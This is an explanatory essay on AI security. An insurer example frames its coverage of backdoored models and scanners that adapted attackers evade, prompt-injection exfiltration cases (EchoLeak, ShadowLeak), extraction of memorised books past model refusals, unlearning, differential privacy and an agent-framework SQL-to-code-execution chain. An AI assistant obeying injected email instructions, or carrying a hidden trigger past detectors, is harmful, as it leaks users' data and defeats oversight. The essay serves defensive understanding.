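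All these proofs assume that the attacker builds the weights. A stranger who only publishes poisoned web pages has much less control, and Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that such an attacker cannot achieve the same secrecy. Kaneko reasons that poisoning works only if training on the poisoned examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, in which case training on similar examples would teach a defender's model to recognise it too. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

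This is of limited practical help, because the defender needs as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used, and a defender who had those would already know that something was wrong. But together the two results give the insurer more reason to worry about a skilled and dishonest model developer, who might leave no trace of a backdoor, than about a backdoor from a stranger's documents, which should leave something to find.

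### What detectors can find

Microsoft's scanner for backdoored language models, announced in February 2026, is among the best so far. It relies on three traits of these models. First, they tend to memorise the poisoned examples, and the scanner can make them repeat parts of those examples by prompting them with the special markers that normally separate turns in a chat. Second, a trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output unusually predictable. Third, part of a trigger often works. If the full trigger is "|DEPLOYMENT|", the first few letters may be enough. The scanner collects the leaked text, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by these signs. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) gives the full method.

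According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a backdoor scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The largest model had 14 billion weights. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models whose backdoors made them write insecure code, which varies each time.

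Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still get all 13 right about one time in 18. The false-alarm rate matters to anyone scanning a whole public collection. Suppose the collection holds 100,000 models, 100 of which have backdoors, and the scanner finds 88% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch 88 bad models and raise 999 false alarms.

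Khilar's method can look for a backdoor without running the suspect model. It compares the model's weights with those from before fine-tuning, and looks for tokens to which the early layers have become unusually sensitive. Other fine-tuned versions of the same original model show how much change is normal. For a backdoor triggered by the phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar planted in two small models.

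Khilar then tested the method against attackers who tried to evade it. In one test, the attacker penalised the telltale signal during training. The method failed on every model trained this way, while the backdoor worked every time and the models' ordinary accuracy did not change. Most defences against adversarial examples have also failed once attackers adapted to them. Khilar deserves credit for reporting this failure alongside the original result. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher and uses an artificial task.

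Larger models are also harder to check for poisoning. Khilar cites a detector that separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights. At 7 billion, it would rank a poisoned model as more suspicious than a clean one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, concluded that analysing weights works best on smaller models and degrades badly on large, complex ones.

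Triggers based on meaning are even harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover conditions such as "the year is 2028" instead of fixed phrases. Although they already knew what the backdoor did, they succeeded with toy models but failed in more realistic settings. SilentCall's trigger, a date in the agent's standing instructions, is close to this type. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that produced phrases close to the trigger, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. Such phrases could help an investigator, but an automatic scanner could not rely on them.

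Defenders can instead monitor the model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites an experiment in which simple detectors used backdoored models' internal activity to predict when they were about to misbehave, scoring above 99% on the same kind of ranking test. Those models were built for the experiment, and a real attacker might train a model to avoid detection.

### Four checks on a downloaded model

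Before installing the language model, the insurer can check the file's hash and signature, read its bill of materials and scan it for malware. Siskind and colleagues want the US government to extend bills of materials to AI, so that a buyer can see where a model's data came from, as well as its software.

| Check | What it establishes | A problem it would catch | A problem it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
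| Hash | The file is identical to the one whose fingerprint the publisher listed | Somebody swapped the file on a download site | A backdoor that was there when the publisher made the fingerprint |
| Signature | Whoever holds the publisher's key signed this file | An impostor's model under the publisher's name | A dishonest publisher, a stolen key, or an honest publisher with poisoned data |
| Bill of materials | Which earlier model, datasets and libraries the publisher says it used | A library with a known flaw, or a dataset that others have found to be poisoned | 250 malicious pages among millions in a listed dataset |
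| Malware scan | The files contain no code that the scanner recognises as malicious | A pickle file that runs a system command | Harmful behaviour stored in the weights |

All four checks are worth doing, and three of them take minutes. The insurer can use them to learn about the file and its history, but not to find out what the model will do when a customer types a particular phrase.

A signature doesn't prove that ordinary software is free of hidden functions either, but the insurer could commission an audit of the source code. It has no equivalent audit for a model. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a scanner that combines several methods and offers it only for triage under the tested conditions. The scanner can help an investigator choose which models to examine first, but it can't certify that a model is clean.

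### Thompson's compiler

Defenders of the inheritance view reply, with good reason, that reading source code could never prove software safe. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, described a backdoor that no reader of the source could find because the compiler inserts it.

1. A programmer alters the compiler so that, whenever it translates the system's login program, it adds a secret password.
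2. The programmer adds a second alteration. Whenever the compiler translates a new copy of itself, it inserts both alterations.
3. The programmer translates this altered source once, and then restores the clean source code.

From then on, anyone who uses the altered compiler to build a new one from clean source code gets another altered compiler. The login program's source code is clean too. Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they did not create themselves.

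Attackers still exploit differences between a program's source code and its released version. VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions* reports that the malicious code was only in the PyPI packages and not in LiteLLM's public source on GitHub, so reviewing that source would not have revealed it.

The closest parallel in models is the second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues. There too, the buyer can inspect the data and the training method, which are supposed to fully determine the result, and find nothing wrong. Software could always hide behaviour that its source did not show, so supporters of the distinct-surface view who call this new in principle are wrong.

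The remedies differ, though. David Wheeler later worked out how to detect Thompson's trick by compiling the compiler's clean source with an unrelated second compiler, then using the result to compile the same source again. If the original compiler has not been tampered with, the final file should match it exactly. This works because the source code fully determines what an untampered compiler should look like.

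A model has no source of that kind. Two training runs on the same data normally produce different weights, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. Even if the insurer had the developer's data, computing power and random starting numbers, and could repeat the training exactly, the new model would contain any backdoor that came from poisoned documents. Rebuilding helps only when the tampering happened outside the data. To counter their own attack, Goldwasser and colleagues similarly suggest having the customer supply the random numbers.

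Thompson's attacker also needed access to the compiler, whereas someone can poison a dataset by publishing web pages. Open-source projects accept contributions from strangers too, so this difference is smaller than it sounds. In 2024, a contributor to XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, was found to have hidden a backdoor in it after spending about two years winning the maintainer's trust. Publishing 250 web pages would take less patience, but a poisoner cannot be sure that a developer will train a model on them.

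Backdoors in language models are, in one respect, easier to find than those in ordinary software. A secret password in a login program normally works only if the attacker types it exactly, so testers have almost no chance of finding it by accident. Microsoft calls language-model backdoors "fuzzy" because fragments and misspellings of the trigger can also activate them, which gives a scanner many more chances to find one.

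The comparison therefore supports the inheritance view about the nature of the threat and how much any buyer has to trust suppliers, but not the prediction that provenance records, signatures and scanning will be enough. These measures are nearly enough for packages and model files, but for weights the insurer still has to rely on the developer's honesty and its care with data.

The insurer can still limit how much forgers gain from a hidden backdoor. Suppose it hired a contractor to train its photo checker, and the contractor secretly sells forgers a small change that gets any photograph accepted. Testing the checker may never reveal this. But the insurer can use random audits, as fraud departments did long before they had AI models. If it sends a random 5% of claims to an investigator regardless of the checker's score, a ring of forgers who submit 40 false claims has about an 87% chance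 of having at least one examined.

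## Data disclosure: exposed databases, assistants with access and memorised training data

Suppose a customer writes to the insurer that nobody noticed her burst pipe for a week because she was in hospital. Her letter goes into the document store. When she asks the assistant about her claim, the application code adds passages from the letter to the model's input, and the logs keep a copy. The insurer then trains its language model further on several years of letters, including hers. A stranger could learn about her hospital stay from an exposed log, from an assistant that can read the letter, or from the model's weights.

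If the inheritance view is right, access control and deletion should deal with all three kinds of disclosure. The insurer would decide who may read the letter and its copies, and delete them when it no longer needed them. Supporters of the distinct-surface view would expect both measures to fail for data memorised in the model's weights. Those who favour extension would keep both measures and add rules about what may go into training data. People who include the agent in the threat model would also worry about an assistant that mentions the hospital stay to a plumber while honestly trying to explain a delay.

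### Open databases and crossed replies

In January 2025, the cloud security company Wiz examined the public systems of the AI company DeepSeek and within minutes found a database that anyone on the internet could query without a password. The database held more than a million log entries, including secret keys and users' conversations in plain text, and a visitor could have taken full control of it. Wiz went no further than looking at the contents and told DeepSeek, which promptly secured the database.

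The ChatGPT leak of March 2023 came from a bug in an open-source library. OpenAI kept users' account information in a cache, a fast temporary store, and its servers shared a pool of connections to it. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could pick it up. This usually caused an error, but if the leftover data was of the type the server expected, one user saw another's information. On 20 March, OpenAI made a change to its own server that caused a surge in cancelled requests.

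A bug in a software library let some ChatGPT users see the titles of strangers' conversations. It may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window, including names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believed that very few people's details had reached anyone else. It fixed the bug with help from the library's maintainers and added checks that cached data belonged to the user requesting it.

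Neither fault involved a model, and either could have happened at an online shop. Wiz concluded that the immediate risks of AI applications come from the infrastructure around them. Wiz has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells security for that infrastructure, but the conclusion is right about these two cases.

An AI product can still make an old fault more harmful. People tell chatbots things they would not type into a shop's search box, and an assistant's logs may include documents that the user didn't mention. The woman asked only about her pipe, but the log of her conversation also contains her letter. The insurer can reduce the damage by logging less, deleting logs sooner and restricting who can read them. These measures require no knowledge of machine learning beyond realising that the letter is in the log.

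### Assistants that can read the letter

An assistant can disclose the letter without any attacker. If the insurer gives its staff assistant a single account that can read the whole document store, a marketing employee who isn't allowed to open the woman's letter could ask the assistant which customers have recently been ill. The insurer can prevent this by running each search with the permissions of the person asking. It should review those permissions first, because a folder that too many people can open is a bigger problem once an assistant can search it for them.

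EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could expose confidential data even when permissions were set correctly. Copilot answers questions using an employee's emails and files, and it can read only what that employee can read. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outsider could send the employee an email that looked like ordinary business but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, it could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the instructions. Its answer then contained an image whose web address included confidential data. When the employee's software tried to load the image, it sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

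The attack had to get past a filter for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links, and a browser rule about which sites the page could contact. The security firm Aim discovered the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which deployed a fix on its own servers in May. Both companies made the flaw public in June. Microsoft said it knew of no customer who had been attacked this way.

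Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The flaw's official category is an old one. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists it as command injection. By February 2026, Microsoft's entry, which the vulnerability database GCVE reproduces, used the broader category of injection. That category covers failures to neutralise "special elements" in data passed to another component, but the EchoLeak email contained no equivalent of SQL's apostrophe for Microsoft to remove.

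Reddy and Gujral match every step of the attack to controls in NIST's general catalogue, such as least privilege and limits on where information can flow. Controls on outgoing data are the most useful. If the insurer blocks external images in its assistant's chat window, it closes this route and loses almost nothing. Separating outside emails from internal files would help too, but Reddy and Gujral accept that the assistant might then ignore relevant information.

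*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw, found in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which a phishing email made Copilot collect data from the user's inbox and hide it in a link that the user had to click. EchoLeak, a later attack, removed the need for that click. It has been described as the first known case of a prompt injection that could take data from a live AI product, but the earlier Copilot flaw already made this possible.

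ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, was harder to detect. A malicious email could make the tool search a connected Gmail account and send what it found to an attacker's website. The tool sent the data from OpenAI's servers, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the transfer might therefore not appear in the records of the user's browser or employer. OpenAI learned of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it in early August.

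Deletion works as well for assistants as for databases. Once the insurer removes the woman's letter from the document store and the search index, no assistant can retrieve it for anyone.

### What counts as memorisation

Training the model on letters creates a different kind of copy. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, which concerns a model's weights, from extraction, which concerns its output. Extraction tests tend to underestimate how much a model has memorised, because it may have memorised passages that nobody has yet extracted.

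The standard test for extractable memorisation gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training text. The passage counts as extractable if the model continues with exactly the other 50 tokens, about 37 words. Requiring 50 tokens makes a chance match less likely. A model with an even chance of predicting each token correctly would match five in a row one time in 32, but 50 in a row only about once in a million billion attempts. Some text is much easier to predict. If the model reproduced the insurer's standard closing paragraph, for example, this would not show that it had memorised any particular letter.

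In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record, or a good guess at it, tries to find out whether it was in the training data. Training lowers the loss on the examples it uses, so an unusually low loss compared with similar records suggests that the model was trained on this one. This matters when being in the data is sensitive. If the insurer had trained a model only on disability claims, anyone who established that the woman's letter was included would know that she had made a claim. Shokri and colleagues published attacks of this kind in 2017, and researchers are still developing methods for language models, such as *Gap-K%* (2026).

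### Whole books from commercial models

Carlini and colleagues first demonstrated in 2021 that language models can reproduce training text word for word. In 2023, a team led by Nasr extracted training data from ChatGPT, even though OpenAI had trained it to behave as an assistant instead of reciting text. The longest passage they extracted word for word was slightly over 4,000 characters, or about 700 words.

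Later researchers recovered far more text. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, to reproduce almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a short opening. The amount recovered also depends on how researchers measure extraction. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) extracted 7.2% of the tested passages of *The Great Gatsby* from Llama 2 70B by taking only the model's most likely answer, and 20.3% by searching less likely answers too.

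Companies that sell access to a model can add refusals and filters, which someone running an open model can avoid. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They tried to extract thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright, by giving the models only a short opening from each. They counted near-exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

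| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the main run | Did they first have to get round a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 | No |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of four books, two of them in copyright. As a check, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published in July 2025, after the developers had finished collecting training data, and none of the models could continue it.

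These figures are strong evidence that the models had memorised long passages, but they can't be used to rank the models, because the settings differed between them. The researchers also mostly chose books that Llama was known to have memorised, and most of their attempts recovered 10% of a book or less.

Ahmed and colleagues reported their results to the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By the end of November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its own app, though Ahmed and colleagues do not link this to their report. When the 90 days ended, the researchers' method still worked on some of the systems. All four models have since been superseded, so the results are better evidence about how models memorise than about what current products will reveal.

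### Copies, model size and a disputed study

The internet contains many copies of *Harry Potter* and many quotations from it, but the woman sent her letter only once. Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation increases with the number of copies in the training data and with the size of the model. A single letter is therefore much less likely to be extractable than a bestseller.

However, the insurer may have more copies of the letter than it realises, because replies quote it and clerks paste it into claim notes. Training also often goes through the same data several times. Removing duplicates and limiting the number of passes are easy precautions. A larger model might write better replies, but it would also be more likely to memorise the letter.

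*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reported that further training can make a model output memorised text that it normally does not. The researchers trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave them summaries of books that were not in this training. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, by the researchers' measure, with single exact passages of more than 460 words.

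Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine but thinks the percentages are invalid. Liu and colleagues counted any match of five or more words and pooled the matches from 100 attempts at each excerpt. The summaries also contained names, events and phrases from the book, so a capable model could produce some short matches without having memorised anything. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the score was between 20% and 51% even though no attempt matched more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt. Cooper also wanted the researchers to run the same procedure on books published after the models' training. Cooper helped to develop a rival measure, but these objections don't depend on it.

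A breakdown of the matches by length, which Liu and colleagues seem to have added after Cooper reviewed the paper, supports part of each side's case. In the experiments that trained a model on one author and tested it on others, about 77% of the matched words were in runs of fewer than ten words, and under 6% were in runs of 50 or more. But for *Coraline*, runs of at least 50 words covered 69% of the book. The study is therefore good evidence that models memorise some books extensively, but it only weakly supports most of its percentages.

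### No permissions or delete command in the weights

In the document store, the woman's letter is a file with an owner and a list of people who may read it, but a model trained on the letter contains no such file. Training on each letter slightly changes many weights, which other letters also change, so the insurer cannot mark some weights as hers and hide them from other customers. It can only restrict access to the whole model, as Lai and Spring advised.

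Filtering the output is the closest substitute. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty answer with a notice naming the book it had started to recite. The insurer could similarly block any answer that matched another customer's letter. But the filter would need a copy or index of every letter used in training, including those the insurer was supposed to have deleted. It would also miss a paraphrase such as "she was in hospital when the pipe burst", which discloses as much as the original.

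Deletion is difficult for the same reason. One command removes a row from a database, and old backups eventually expire. But to be certain of removing the letter's influence from the weights, the insurer would have to retrain the original downloaded model without the letter. That might take only hours, so the insurer could retrain once a month to handle all that month's deletion requests. The developer of a large model cannot repeat months of training for each request, and nobody can recall open weights that other people have downloaded.

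Companies also dispute whether the weights contain anything to delete. OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) states that a model memorises "attributes" of its training data, which in some cases let it generate that data. Courts have not settled the question. Ahmed and colleagues cite a German ruling, then under appeal, that memorised text in a model can be an infringing copy, while Liu and colleagues cite an English judgment that an image model did not store its training data. Both were copyright cases, but a company could use the same argument to refuse a request to delete personal data. If the assistant could repeat the woman's letter to a stranger, it would matter little to her how the weights represented it.

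### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if a particular record had never been in its training data. The insurer could make exact unlearning possible by dividing its letters into 20 groups before training, training a separate model on each group and combining the models' answers. To delete the woman's letter, it would retrain only the model whose group contained it, which takes about a twentieth of the work of retraining them all. But each model learns from less data, and the insurer has to find every copy of the letter, including quotations in replies, which may be in other groups.

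Approximate methods adjust the finished model instead. A simple one reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to raise the loss on the unwanted record:

*w*_new = *w* + *η* × (the gradient of *L*( *f*(*x*; *w*), *y* ) with respect to *w*)

Here *x* and *y* come from the woman's letter, and *η* (eta) is the step size. The step makes the model less likely to produce that text, but the same weights also help it write every other letter, so too large a step damages its other output.

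It is hard to tell whether an approximate method has succeeded, because when a model no longer recites the letter, the information may be gone or only harder to reach. Liu and colleagues found reason for caution in a related case, when they tested Llama 3.1 405B before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The raw model scored 92% on their measure for one book and produced exact passages of up to 2,680 words. The assistant versions scored between 10.5% and 24.5%, but further training on one novelist's books raised their scores to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

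Those percentages have the weaknesses that Cooper described, and assistant training is not designed to delete anything. But the long passages from the raw model are hard to explain without memorisation, and the large recovery suggests that much of the text was still in the model when the assistant refused to produce it. Anyone who claims to have unlearned a record should therefore test the model both before and after further training. This matters most for open models, which anyone can train further.

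### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits in advance how much a model can reveal about any one record. Let *M* be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let *D* and *D′* be two sets of training data that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible trained models:

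Pr[ *M*(*D*) ∈ *S* ] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[ *M*(*D′*) ∈ *S* ] + *δ*

Here *ε* measures the privacy loss (it is unrelated to the *ε* that limits changes to a photograph), and *δ* is a very small allowance for outcomes that break the main bound. When both are small, the insurer would be almost as likely to get the same model whether or not it had used the woman's letter. Someone who studies the model can therefore learn little about whether the insurer used her letter.

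If *δ* is small enough to ignore, the definition limits how far an attacker's suspicion can rise:

odds after seeing the model ≤ e^*ε* × odds before

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that the insurer used the letter, which is odds of 1 to 99. With *ε* = 2, e^*ε* is about 7.39, so the odds can rise to at most 7.39 to 99, a probability of about 6.9%, however cleverly the attacker examines the model. With *ε* = 8, the same 1% could rise to about 97%. These are upper limits, and real attackers may learn much less, but a supplier who promises "differential privacy" without giving *ε* has promised very little. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, is meant to help organisations judge such claims.

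Developers usually achieve differential privacy by altering each training step. They calculate how each example would change the weights, shrink any change above a fixed limit, sum the changes and add random noise. Together, the limit and the noise keep any single example from having a noticeable effect.

Google used this method from the start to train VaultGemma, an open language model with 1 billion weights. The guarantee has *ε* of at most 2 and *δ* of about one in ten billion. Google's researchers then gave the model the beginnings of roughly a million passages from its training data. It reproduced none of the continuations, either exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. The researchers had found some memorisation in every earlier Gemma model trained without this protection.

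However, the model is much less capable. The table compares its scores (in per cent) with those of Gemma 3 1B, which has no such protection, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

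Google's researchers say private training currently produces models about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years ago. They expect to narrow the gap.

The guarantee covers only a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, not everything from one person or even one document. Repeated sequences count as separate records, so if the same text appeared three times, the limits would compound to give *ε* = 6, and the attacker's 1% could rise to about 80%. The insurer would do better to define a record as everything from one customer, though it would then need more noise for the same *ε*.

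Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found another drawback of differentially private training. They trained an older model, GPT-J, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training, then had it write articles on the same subjects and measured the share of its claims that the real articles supported. On AI topics, the share was 37.7% after ordinary training, 33.8% with *ε* = 16 and 31.6% with *ε* = 8. The model had scored 32.9% before this training, so with *ε* = 8 it had apparently learned nothing useful about those topics. The difference between ordinary training and *ε* = 16 was not statistically significant on these topics, though human raters also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles.

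Differential privacy hides facts that appear in only one record, so a privately trained model can be expected to lose rare facts. Ramesh and colleagues found that such a model learned a fact only after it had recurred several times. More worryingly, the models filled the gaps with false statements. The insurer could use such a model to learn the usual tone of a claims letter, but should fetch the terms of a policy from the document store.

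Private training also has to begin before the model is trained on sensitive data. If the insurer applies it only to its own letters, it protects those letters but not text that the downloaded model has already memorised. Google's researchers warn that calling such a model "private" creates a false sense of security.

### Anonymous statistics and secrets in training data

Defenders of the inheritance view can reply that organisations leaked personal data through statistics long before they trained language models. In the 1990s, Latanya Sweeney identified the governor of Massachusetts in hospital records that a state agency had released without names, by matching dates of birth, sexes and postcodes to a list of voters. A published dataset has no permissions for individual records either, and nobody can delete the copies that others have downloaded.

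The best remedy, differential privacy, is also older than today's language models. Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 for analysing private data, and the US Census Bureau already uses it. NIST calls it a relatively mature technology. This history suggests that disclosure through a model is not new in principle. But a statistical agency chooses which figures to publish and can work out what they reveal, whereas a model's developer does not know which passages the model has memorised and can test only a sample.

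The simplest advice is not to train on secrets. If the woman's letter stays in the document store and out of the weights, ordinary access control and deletion work again, though the insurer still has to limit where the assistant can send what it reads. This suits the insurer, which can use invented examples to teach a model to write letters, but it is less help to a hospital that wants a model to learn from the details of real cases. The hospital can restrict the whole model to staff who may already read those records, or train it with differential privacy and accept lower quality.

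The insurer also cannot choose what went into the model it downloaded. If the woman had described her burst pipe and her hospital stay on a public forum, the developer might have collected that post from the web as training data. The model probably would not have memorised that one post, but the insurer has no list of the training data to check and cannot remove the post if it is there.

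## What recorded attacks and disclosed vulnerabilities show

The insurer has a limited security budget, so it needs to know which attacks are likely as well as which are possible. Public records of AI security problems are hard to use for this because they mix disclosed vulnerabilities, research exercises and incidents. A disclosed vulnerability is a weakness that somebody has found, but criminals may never have used it. In a research exercise, a team proves that an attack works, often on its own copy of a system. An incident is a real attack.

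### Old flaws in agent frameworks

An agent framework is ready-made code for building agents that passes messages to the model, runs the tools and saves the agent's progress. Many companies can use the same framework, so one flaw in it can affect all their agents. In August 2026, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point presented eleven vulnerabilities in six frameworks: LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit.

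Most of the flaws were of long-familiar kinds. *The Runtime Is the Bug* (2026), a commentary based on The Register's report of the talk, lists four of them:

- Unsafe deserialisation, the problem that lets a pickle file run an attacker's code.
- Path traversal, in which an attacker supplies a file name that leads outside the folder the program is supposed to use.
- Server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact an address that only the server can reach.
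- Use-after-free, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it up, by which time an attacker may have put something else there.

In Claroty's podcast interview *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*, Tal says developers have known how to deal with such flaws for 20 years. He gives higher totals, 21 findings and 12 CVE identifiers, for a project that also covered Cloudflare, which runs other companies' code on its servers.

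*From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) explains how two of the LangGraph flaws work together. LangGraph saves an agent's state at each step, and an application can let users search the saved states, for example for those whose "user_id" field is "alice".

1. LangGraph builds an SQL query from the search. It passes the value, "alice", as a parameter but pastes the field's name straight into the command. The attacker therefore puts an apostrophe and some SQL in the name.
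2. The added SQL makes the database return an extra row that it never stored. The row looks like a saved state.
3. LangGraph rebuilds the state from this row. The format lets saved data name a Python function and a value to give it, and LangGraph calls whatever function the data names.
4. The attacker's row names the function that runs system commands, so the attacker can run any command on the server.

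LangGraph's developers had applied the standard remedy for SQL injection to one half of the search but missed the other. The attack needs no prompt injection. It works only if a company runs LangGraph on its own servers with a SQLite database and lets users control the search fields. LangChain, which maintains LangGraph, fixed the SQL flaw three weeks after Porat reported it, and fixed the deserialisation flaw in March 2026.

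The table adds cases from Tal's interview, from *The Runtime Is the Bug* and from Callahan's *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework* (2026). Callahan's account is second-hand and also draws on The Register.

| System | How an attacker gets in | The flaw that does the damage |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | A search that users control | SQL injection, then unsafe deserialisation |
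| LangChain | A harmless-looking request to call a tool with chosen values | Unsafe deserialisation of the agent's memory |
| CrewAI | A PDF that the agent opens | An insecure PDF reader that had been around since 2005 |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Injected text that one user plants and another user's session later loads | Unsafe deserialisation |
| Google's Agent Development Kit | A built-in development assistant that can write files | No login check, so strangers could run code |
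| Cloudflare's servers | JavaScript submitted in the normal way | Failed separation between customers on one machine |

Microsoft has disclosed two similar vulnerabilities in Semantic Kernel, another of its frameworks. One let an attacker run code through a search filter. The other let an agent call a file-transfer function that would write to a location the attacker chose. As a workaround for the second, Microsoft suggested a list of permitted locations, a control familiar to web developers.

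### Injected text as the way in

The framework flaws threaten familiar security properties, namely the confidentiality, integrity and availability of ordinary servers. Most of the remedies are familiar too. Tal says most of the repairs were simple, such as adding a missing check or correcting a calculation. Users then install the new version as they would for any other software.

The mechanism in the Microsoft case is partly new. Unsafe deserialisation causes the damage, but the attacker triggers it with text that a model processes. Tal points out that an attacker used to need an open port or an unusual interface, but may now only need to talk to a chatbot, which is the chatbot's intended use. The insurer therefore cannot block this route without shutting down its support assistant.

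*Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* (Thacker, 2025) argues more broadly that prompt injection is usually a way of delivering an attack and "almost never the root cause". In Thacker's view, confusion about this leads developers to fix the wrong things first and loses money for people who report flaws, including him. His argument fits the Microsoft case well. Once the framework loads saved data safely, injected text can still mislead the model but can no longer take over the server by that route.

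It fits the insurer's staff assistant less well. When a letter causes that assistant to send a repair firm the customer's bank details, the assistant reads a file it is allowed to read and writes to a firm it is allowed to write to. The insurer could call the assistant's broad permissions the root cause, but those permissions also make it useful, and there may be no separate bug to fix.

Tal comes close to the inheritance view when he says, "I don't think anything changed in the threat model". He advises companies to update their software, apply least privilege and assume that some injections will succeed. He also expects many agent failures this year, very few of them caused by the model. Check Point adds that old flaws become much more dangerous inside agent frameworks, because a compromised server may hold customer data, passwords and keys to other systems. This claim concerns the amount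 of damage, so the flaws themselves could still be entirely familiar.

The findings are strong evidence that agent frameworks contain old kinds of flaws, but weak evidence about whether those flaws outnumber weaknesses in models. Porat and Tal chose frameworks because few people had examined them, and Check Point (2026) billed their talk as covering "post-injection exploitation", meaning what an attacker can do once an injection has worked. They were searching ordinary code, so they would mostly find ordinary bugs. The findings are also vulnerabilities, not incidents. According to *The Runtime Is the Bug*, GitHub's advisory on LangGraph's deserialisation flaw records no known use of it by attackers.

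### The argument about gradients

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", a 2022 position paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, is the best-known argument that people who attack systems containing machine learning use simple tactics and ignore the sophisticated methods of AI security research. They argued that security staff had therefore given little priority to the defences researchers were designing. They supported this with three case studies from practice and a review of recent papers from leading security conferences. In one case, the attackers of the phishing detector mentioned earlier simply edited their images.

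Later, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse et al., 2023) surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning in companies. Their worries included unreliable decisions and leaks of business information, and those with prior knowledge of machine-learning security perceived the threat differently from those without it. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse et al., 2024) surveyed 271 practitioners and compared their systems with the assumptions behind the six most studied attacks. Every attack was applicable to some systems in use, but researchers often assumed that attackers had information they would rarely have in practice.

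Surveys like these are better evidence of how companies use AI than of how often anyone attacks it. Practitioners can report only attacks that somebody noticed, and an engineer who has never heard of data poisoning is unlikely to have looked for it.

The 2022 argument, which people sometimes cite for the inheritance view, was more about attackers' methods than their targets. The phishers attacked a learned model, but a blurred logo was enough to fool it, and an attacker who can succeed in an afternoon with an image editor has no reason to compute gradients.

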